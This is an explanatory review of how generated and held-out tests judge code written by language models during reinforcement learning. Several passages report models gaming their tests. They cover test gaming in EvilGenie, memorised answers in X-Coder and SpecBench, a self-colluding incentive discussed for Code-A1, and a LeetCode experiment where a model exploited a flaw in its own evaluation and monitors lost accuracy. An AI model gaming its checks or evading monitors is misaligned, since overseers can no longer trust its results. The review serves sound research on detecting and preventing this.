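Adding tests to a weak suite reliably reduces false positives. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports that altering existing inputs to create new tests and filtering the problems cut the false positive rate from 62 to 4 per cent. Each new input was kept only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. Many problems still had tests that let slow programs through, consistent with HardTestGen's later findings.

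*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) measured more directly how often added tests reject correct programs. The researchers had to repair the CodeContests tests before training models to write faster programs. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs that generate test inputs, and took the expected outputs from agreement among human solutions. On 257 problems, the added tests cut the mean false-positive rate from 8.27 to 2.11 per cent, but also lowered the pass rate of correct programs from 99.99 to 89.98 per cent.

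When a program fails a new test, the test may be wrong, as it often was in Zhang's audit, or the program may have been wrong all along. To deal with this, Chambon and colleagues filtered tests, solutions and whole problems, which left 2,723 of the 3,928 problems with validated solutions. They warn that strict filtering can favour easy problems, because it discards those where new tests produce the most failures.

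The extra correctness tests greatly reduced false positives, but training with them did not raise scores on LiveCodeBench. The 32B model solved 55.3 per cent of problems at the first attempt with the added tests and 56.4 per cent without them. For a 7B model, the figures were 42.6 and 44.2 per cent. LiveCodeBench uses small inputs, so it may miss some of the benefit.

### Variety

SAGA, the method from Zihan Ma and colleagues, draws on human submissions to make tests more varied. A language model examines ten correct solutions to a problem to find the special cases they handle, and compares failed submissions with the same person's corrected version. It then writes scripts that generate test inputs, and a correct solution produces the expected outputs. The table gives results with 50 tests per problem on 270 recent contest problems, each with about 41 wrong human submissions.

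| Method | Wrong programs caught | Problems where it caught every wrong program | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestChain (a model writes inputs and outputs) | 68.3% | 11.9% | 50.1% |
| EvalPlus (altered inputs) | 71.1% | 15.2% | 79.3% |
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% | 79.4% |
| SAGA with a simpler prompt | 84.5% | 19.1% | 96.2% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% | 94.1% |

SAGA had an advantage because its input included failed submissions, the kind of program it was then tested on. A version given only correct solutions still caught 88.0 per cent of wrong programs, and every wrong program on 26.1 per cent of problems, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the failed submissions.

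The diversity ratio alone is a poor guide to the quality of a test suite. EvalPlus and random inputs have almost the same ratio but differ by ten points in the share of wrong programs caught, and the simpler prompt has a higher ratio than full SAGA. A test counts towards the ratio even if other tests catch all the same programs, so a high ratio doesn't show that the suite reaches the hard-to-find faults, which is what matters.

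The researchers argue that test suites written by language models contain similar tests because models make similar mistakes, while human mistakes vary more. Missing human mistakes matters less when a model wrote all the programs being judged. However, when the researchers took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests, LeetCode rejected 20 per cent of them on medium problems and 40 per cent on hard ones. The researchers expect SAGA's tests to improve training, but their evidence is about judging programs.

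### Rewarding a model for tests that expose faults

Developers can train a model to write better tests instead of prompting for them. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires the resulting suite to accept the reference solution and reject plausible wrong programs. A reward that covers only the first requirement leads to trivial tests. The table applies such a reward, and the one CURE uses, to a group of two copies of A, two of B and four of C, the program that skips the sort.

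| Generated test | Programs that pass | Reward if all correct programs pass | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median([5]) == 5` | A, B, C | 1 | 0 |
| `median([3,1,2]) == 2` | A, B | 1 | 4 |
| `median([4,1,3,2]) == 2.5` | A | 1 | 6 |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` | B | 0 | −2 |

Under the simple rule, the first test gets the same reward as the third and is less likely to have a mistake in its expected output, so a model learns to write tests like the first. CURE instead gives one point for each wrong program that a valid test rejects. If a correct program fails the test, CURE deducts a point for each wrong program that passes. A wrong test that nothing passes gets 0, which is reasonable because it doesn't affect the ranking. Wang and colleagues derived this reward from μ, the quantity that determines whether more tests improve a ranking.

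CURE raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and 14B by an average of 5.3 points over five benchmarks. When the models chose among 16 programs using 16 of their own tests, the gain was 9.0 points. The 5.3-point gain is weak evidence about generated tests, because CURE rewards programs only for passing the trusted tests that come with each training task.

Two further experiments are more informative. In the first, GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 programs per task. Selecting among them with its own tests gave an average accuracy of 48.3 per cent, while selecting with tests from the CURE-trained 4B model gave 53.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the 4B model's tests improve selection, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from their greater accuracy and how much from their greater independence. In the second, the 4B model's tests provided the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B. After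 150 steps, the improvement was comparable to that from trusted tests. This supports the claim about trained models, but the 4B model had learned to write tests using trusted tests, and 150 steps are too few to rule out a later decline.

*ATGen* (2025), which trains a test writer against programs whose bugs become harder to catch, found a difference in the same direction. A 3B code model trained with rewards from its tests scored clearly higher on APPS and Codeforces problems than copies trained with rewards from two other test writers. The comparison didn't include human-written tests, so it doesn't show that generated tests can replace them.

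### One model or two

CURE uses one model to write both programs and tests, which creates a possible conflict of interest. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, a different group, argue that such a model may collude with itself if it can see its own program while writing the tests. Their reward formula makes the incentive easy to see. Let p be the share of tests the program passes and v the share of tests that are valid. Before any record of past failures exists, the program earns p and the test suite earns v/2 + (1 − p)/2. A model that collects both rewards gets

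1/2 + v/2 + p/2

which rises with p. Its best strategy is to write valid tests that its own program passes, such as one-item lists. This incentive disappears if training credits each answer only with its own reward, although the model may still misread the task in the same way both times. The researchers argue that collusion is a danger but don't measure it. Their single-model comparison keeps the program hidden from the test writer to prevent it.

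Code-A1 trains a model that writes programs and a model that writes tests, with opposing rewards, and lets the test writer read the program it is trying to break. In one example, a function meant to find three numbers with a given sum did not skip duplicate answers, and the fixed tests missed this. After training, the test writer produced inputs full of repeated numbers, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the fault. Code-A1 also stores tests that earlier programs failed, which keeps old mistakes from returning.

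The table gives the average score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| Fixed tests | 56.2 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| One model, program hidden | 55.9 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Code-A1 | 57.0 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Code-A1's gains over fixed tests are between 0.4 and 1.0 points. The paper describes these tests as human-annotated, but its tasks come from KodCode, and according to He and colleagues, language models wrote that dataset's questions, solutions and tests. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Code-A1 matches human test writers.

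Using separate models to write the code and the tests doesn't seem to help by itself. When Code-A1's test writer couldn't see the program, the 1.5B score fell to 55.0, slightly below the single-model result. The benefit apparently comes from letting the test writer read the program, and using two models is one way to do that without the conflict of interest. Nobody has compared this setup with a single model that can also read its program.

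The two models also start as copies of the same network, so they may misread a task in the same way despite their opposing rewards. Code-A1 addresses this by using a reference solution to replace every wrong expected output before running the test on the program. Without correction, only 27 to 37 per cent of the trained test writers' expected outputs were right on a separate benchmark. Showing the test writer a faulty program would be risky without this correction, because Huang and colleagues found that doing so makes expected outputs less accurate.

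UTRL is another method with two competing models. According to the summary in *RM -RF* (2026), a 3B model trained this way wrote better tests than one trained on examples, and better than GPT-4.1. However, a test writer may adapt to the particular model it was trained against, so *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, recommends freezing the test writer and evaluating it on new tasks, using incorrect programs from an independent source and code models from other families.

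### Trusted material and costs

All of these methods rely on some trusted solutions or tests. CURE needs no reference solutions, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that it still trains with reference supervision.

| Method | Trusted material | What its results support |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRM | Reference solutions, to train the test writer | Better selection |
| HardTestGen | Up to eight human-written solutions per problem | Fewer false positives; a better trained model in one comparison |
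| Chambon and colleagues | Verified correct and incorrect human submissions | Fewer false positives |
| SAGA | Ten correct solutions per problem, and failed submissions | Fewer false positives |
| CURE | Tests for every training task | Better selection; a better trained model |
| UTRL | Reference solutions during training | Better tests |
| Code-A1 | A reference solution for every training task | Slightly better trained models and selection |

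In HardTestGen, SAGA and the study by Chambon and colleagues, trusted programs also supply every expected output. Their results are about choosing better inputs and may not carry over to tests whose expected outputs a model has guessed.

Writing tests with HardTestGen costs about 23 US cents per problem, and checking a program takes 5.1 seconds of processor time, which is little compared with the rest of training. Selecting among 200 programs with 100 unit tests, as in the CodeRM experiment, requires 20,000 runs per task. Using a specialised model to write the tests can reduce the cost. On LiveBench, GPT-4o-mini cost about 1.1 cents per task when it wrote its own tests and 0.5 cents when the CURE-trained model wrote them, though the second figure covers only payments for GPT-4o-mini.

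Invalid tests are the more serious problem. Chambon and colleagues cite a finding that only 67.1 per cent of the altered inputs in the original CodeContests obeyed the problems' rules. A valid test can also be too strict. On one problem about paths through a tree, all three slow programs in the sample failed on HardTestGen's large inputs, but the only correct program also timed out.

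## Can held-out checks reveal or prevent the divergence?

Developers use held-out tests to measure the gap between the pass rate and correctness, to decide when to stop training or which *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep, and to reject or penalise programs during training. Measuring the gap feeds no information from these tests back into the model, choosing a checkpoint feeds back a little, and penalising programs feeds back a great deal.

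### From measuring to rejecting

On the median task with the wrong third test, holding out `median([6,5]) == 5.5` would reveal that best-of-n correctness peaks at n = 2. Stopping there would achieve the peak of 39 per cent correct but can't increase it.

The developer could instead reject every program that fails the held-out test. That removes B, but if the rule also requires a pass on all three generated tests, A still fails the incorrect one and no program earns a reward. Suppose the model then writes Program D, which averages the two middle values if the list has exactly two items and otherwise returns the lower one. D passes all four tests, so training will reinforce D alone. The held-out test has become a fourth training test, and the developer would need a new one, such as `median([4,1,3,2]) == 2.5`, to expose D.

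Hiding the text of the tests doesn't prevent overfitting, because pass/fail results also give the model information. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) had a model revise 220 patches that had failed generated tests. Afterwards, 22 passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. When the model saw only whether its patch had passed, fewer patches passed the generated tests, slightly fewer passed the hidden ones, and overfitting remained common.

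Choosing checkpoints wears out a held-out set much more slowly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated use can overfit a held-out set, but also derives guarantees from description length: a choice that takes few bits to describe can't fit the data closely. Picking one of ten checkpoints takes 3.3 bits. With 500 held-out tasks, a standard bound puts a single checkpoint's score within 6.1 points of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence. The margin is 7.7 points if it must cover ten checkpoints at once, and about 12 after five rounds of picking one of ten, changing a setting and training again. But rewarding eight programs on each of the 500 tasks produces 4,000 verdicts in one pass, and the margin then exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. (These are worst cases, and real errors are usually smaller.)

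### The best of ten equal checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score biases that score upward, even if the held-out set is used only once. Suppose ten checkpoints each solve exactly 50 per cent of all possible tasks, and the developer scores them on 100 held-out tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score averages 57.7 per cent, which is 1.54 standard errors too high, and the chosen checkpoint would average 50 per cent on fresh tasks. Checkpoints from one run usually succeed and fail on similar tasks, which reduces the bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the highest score averages 53.4 per cent. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, it averages 52.4 per cent if the errors are independent and 51.1 per cent if they are correlated at 0.8.

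Noise in checkpoint scores can look like over-optimisation. If ten checkpoints are equally good, one of the first nine will score highest nine times out of ten, so the curve will appear to peak and then decline even though the model has not got worse.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 training runs on mathematics and commonsense questions. They chose the most accurate checkpoint using half of the evaluation questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 on the other (95 per cent interval −0.22 to 0.34). Choosing by validation loss did 0.76 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. This is a reason for concern about CodeDPO, whose developers chose models that way. However, these runs trained models to imitate worked answers, not to optimise a test reward.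 Going back to an earlier checkpoint could help far more in a run that collapses.

The bias is less of a problem when a developer tests whether a later update beats the chosen checkpoint. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the checkpoint's inflated score makes it harder for an update to look like an improvement, so developers don't mistake a worse update for a better one more often. The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's performance is to keep two sets of held-out tasks, choose the checkpoint with one, and evaluate it on the other only once.

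### What makes a check independent

Here, a check is independent of the training tests if a wrong program's success on those tests doesn't make it more likely to pass the check. New tests aren't necessarily independent. Suppose the writer who thinks the lower middle value is the median supplies ten more tests, five with odd-length lists and five with even-length lists, such as `median([8,2,6,4]) == 4`. If these are used as held-out tests, the wrong program, B, scores 100 per cent and the correct one, A, scores 50. But B fails the single test `median([6,5]) == 5.5`, written by someone who knows the definition.

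Usually the developer doesn't know whether the writer has misread the task. Suppose the chance of a misreading is 10 per cent and the program is equally likely to be A or B. If the writer is right and half the tests have even-length lists, B passes all ten about once in a thousand tries, but if the writer shares B's misreading, B always passes. If the program passes all ten tests, the odds are about 8.9 to 1 in favour of A, and passing ninety more from the same writer would raise them only to 9 to 1. Passing one even-length test from a second writer, who also misreads one task in ten but does so independently of the first, raises them to about 80 to 1. If the second writer repeats half of the first one's misreadings, the odds rise only to 17 to 1.

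### Who should write the check?

The easiest held-out check is to have the same model write tests in a fresh session, where it can't see the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that asking a model to reason step by step or verify its own tests didn't make up for having seen such code. Tests written from the task description alone still caught more faults. Neither the number of tests nor code coverage explained the difference, and the most likely cause is better expected outputs. But a fresh session removes only what the model has just seen. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) observes that withholding the code "controls information flow, not semantic independence", because both sessions can misread the specification in the same way.

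On larger projects, such tests may be too inaccurate even to measure the gap. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong ones. The last column of the table gives J, the difference between the two rejection rates.

| Test writer | Suites that reject a wrong implementation | Suites that reject the correct one | J |
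|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 13.0% | 44.1% | −0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 64.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 50.8% | 69.9% | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 57.8% | 0.26 |

With a negative J, rejecting whatever fails the suite would do harm. The first column rests on only 7 to 20 projects per model and has very wide intervals. Between 11 and 24 per cent of the suites wouldn't run, which may account for some of the false alarms. Still, a suite written this way may be no better than having none.

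The evidence is mixed on whether using a different model to write the tests helps by bringing in different mistakes. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after a software upgrade. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge case that a person had written from the release notes cut this to 6.5 per cent, and instead adding up to three inputs from a model that hadn't seen the repairs cut it to 7.0. But models testing their own repairs did no worse than models testing each other's, and the most capable test writer did best. That comparison covered only 21 tasks and four model families. In another experiment, where models wrote whole programs, adding the edge case cut acceptance of wrong programs from 51.7 to 11.4 per cent for an open model, gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3 to 48.1 for the stronger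 GPT-5.6-luna, whose few mistakes were harder to catch.

Changing the model does little to prevent mistakes that come from the task description. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) collected programs from 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. The failures fell into a few families of bugs that recurred across the combinations, and most came from weaknesses in the specification.

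A trusted reference solution directly addresses the problem of wrong expected outputs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' apparent accuracy on tests they had written exceeded their accuracy on the official tests by up to 40 per cent. When the models supplied only random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the excess was at most 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues' low acceptance rates also depended on a trusted source of expected outputs, the old program running on the old software. This approach requires that somebody has already solved the task, and a single solution can't show which other answers are valid.

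Human-written tests are less likely to repeat a model's misreading, but they can be very weak, as in MBPP. If the description is at fault, people can misread it too. For a held-out set, a person's time is probably best spent settling the doubtful cases and writing a few tests for them, since a single edge case had such a large effect in the upgrade study.

A reviewer who reads the code doesn't need expected outputs and can notice a fault that no test input triggers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, ten of them code. Two reviews by the model that wrote the documents found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different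 model.

### Why held-out tests did poorly in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared held-out tests directly with code review in *EVILGENIE* and found that the tests performed worse. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in a setting where the tests were easy to game. For each problem, they held out a random 30 per cent of the existing tests, up to ten. They also monitored the test files for changes and had language models judge the final programs. People then reviewed the programs that any of these methods had flagged.

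Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven had gamed the tests, and three were heuristics, which handle some inputs properly and guess the rest. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three more heuristic programs passed every test, including the held-out ones. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. On the nine ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. The judge comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers didn't read every unflagged program, so the judge's true error rate may be higher.

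The way the researchers chose the held-out tests explains much of this. A random split gives both parts the same blind spots. If only one test in a suite of 20 exposes a fault, that test has a 30 per cent chance of being held out. If no test exposes the fault, splitting the suite can't help.

The judge was also asked only whether a program was a genuine attempt, but for Program B the question is whether it is correct. B is a genuine attempt, as were the four honest failures that the judge rightly cleared and the held-out tests caught. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly notes that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without gaming anything. A developer looking for wrong programs therefore needs the hidden tests, whatever the model was trying to do.

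Hidden tests work well against crude shortcuts. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs from a model trained by reinforcement learning and found 60 with memorised or guessed answers. Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

Held-out checks can also reveal much larger gaps if they differ in kind from the visible tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database or a compiler. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. Nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but Claude Code's held-out score was 43 to 48 points lower. On one compiler task, a search procedure found a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. It discarded this compiler for a program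 that had memorised visible cases, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and 0 per cent of the held-out ones.

Combined features are harder to get right, so an incomplete program will show a gap between visible and held-out scores even before any optimisation. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in treating any positive gap as a sign of gaming. The compiler is better evidence, because its visible score rose while its held-out score fell. Moving combined tests into the visible suite shrank the database gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler gap by 25.

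### Checks that change the reward

An experiment on LeetCode problems compared ways of using a check during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps in a setting with a flaw that let programs interfere with their own evaluation. After training without monitors, the model exploited the flaw in 79 per cent of its answers. The researchers then added monitors and tried two responses to a flagged program. The *penalty* cancelled the reward for correctness, and *screening* dropped the program from the update.

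A monitor that took its verdicts from the full LeetCode tests cut exploitation to about 0 per cent with the penalty and 0.9 per cent with screening. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. When the researchers corrupted the verdicts so that the monitor was 90 per cent accurate, the model learned to exploit the flaw in one of three penalty runs, and the average exploitation rate was 15 per cent. Yet a monitor that used the model's internal activations, and was only about 80 per cent accurate, kept the rate at 0 in all three penalty runs. As with test errors, overall accuracy didn't determine how much exploitation occurred, but models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems.

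The failed run shows why a good check may not be enough. An honest wrong answer and an exploit that the monitor caught each earned 0.5 for correct formatting, while an exploit that it missed earned 3.5. At 90 per cent accuracy, exploits earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than an honest failure. The same reasoning applies to wrong programs under an all-or-nothing reward. If a habit always passes the training tests and a check catches a share d of the resulting programs, the habit earns 1 − d on average, while an honest attempt earns s, its chance of success. Where the model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the check has to catch more than 95 per cent of these programs for honest attempts to earn more, and it will miss every one that falls in its blind spot.

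Monitors also lost accuracy in the runs that went wrong, by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one such run, the model's answers grew much longer, and the language model monitoring them was worst at judging long answers. There were too few runs to prove that the model had learned to evade the monitor. The experiment studied interference, not wrong programs that pass without it, and developers seldom have a monitor that has access to the ground truth. Gupta and Joshi found a related decline outside training, where one checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one.

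Developers can run a second checker before training, so that its verdicts are not fed to the model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately flawed checkers and stricter versions, and ran both on wrong answers designed to expose the flaws. The flawed code checker accepted 55.7 per cent of the wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none. The cases that the flawed checker accepts and the strict one rejects are the most useful in practice, because each points to something the developer can repair before training, much as Zhang's audit did for MBPP.

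Ray then let two simple search procedures optimise against the checkers for mathematics and for structured commands. Against the flawed mathematics checker, one procedure reached an average reward of 0.97, while the strict checker accepted 15 per cent of its answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the gap between reward and strict acceptance was necessarily zero, because both numbers came from the same checker. Ray trained no language model, and wrote the flaws, the fixes and the test cases. In a separate study of 20 programs, the strict code checker accepted none of the 16 wrong ones, which is compatible with a true rate of accepting wrong programs of up to about 17 per cent.

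### Reading the curves

A useful plot shows the training reward, the same programs' results on held-out tests, and a score on tasks outside the training set. The first two lines separate if the model is fitting the particular tests used in training. If only the third line lags, the model may simply be learning the training tasks better than new ones.

If reward and held-out score rise together, optimisation is still helping by this measure, even when the gap between them is large. But both would also rise if the held-out suite shared the training tests' misreading of the task, so it is worth reading some of the programs that have recently begun to pass.

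If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score levels off, further training may be teaching the model only to pass the generated tests. The held-out score may also have reached the maximum that errors in the held-out tests allow. If one held-out suite in ten contains a wrong test and a program must pass every test, even a perfect model will score about 90 per cent. Examining the tasks where the generated and held-out tests give different results should show which explanation is right.

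If the held-out score falls while the reward rises, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint and find the behaviour that training has been rewarding. The direction of the two curves matters more than whether they cross, which depends on where they started. A short trial may end before the divergence appears. Gupta and Joshi cite one run in which reward and true quality diverged at about step 250 and another at about step 450. They recommend logging a trusted score beside the reward and reporting both the final and the best checkpoint.

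The table gives approximate 95 per cent margins, in percentage points, with one program per task. The middle column assumes that 10 per cent of programs pass the training tests but fail the held-out ones, and none do the reverse. The last column assumes that a later checkpoint loses 6 per cent of tasks and gains 4 per cent.

| Held-out tasks | A single score near 50% | A gap of 10 points between two suites | A fall of 2 points between checkpoints |
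|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 | ±6.2 |
| 164 (the size of HumanEval) | ±7.7 | ±4.6 | ±4.8 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±2.9 | ±3.1 |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 | ±1.5 | ±1.5 |

On 164 tasks, a 10-point gap between suites is clearly real, but a 2-point fall between checkpoints could easily be noise. A fall that small exceeds its margin of error only with nearly 1,000 tasks. Generating more programs per task reduces the error from sampling programs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. These margins also cover only one training run. In the LeetCode experiment, some runs ended with almost no exploitation and others with a great deal, even though they differed only in random seed. Adding held-out tasks to a single run would not have revealed this variation.
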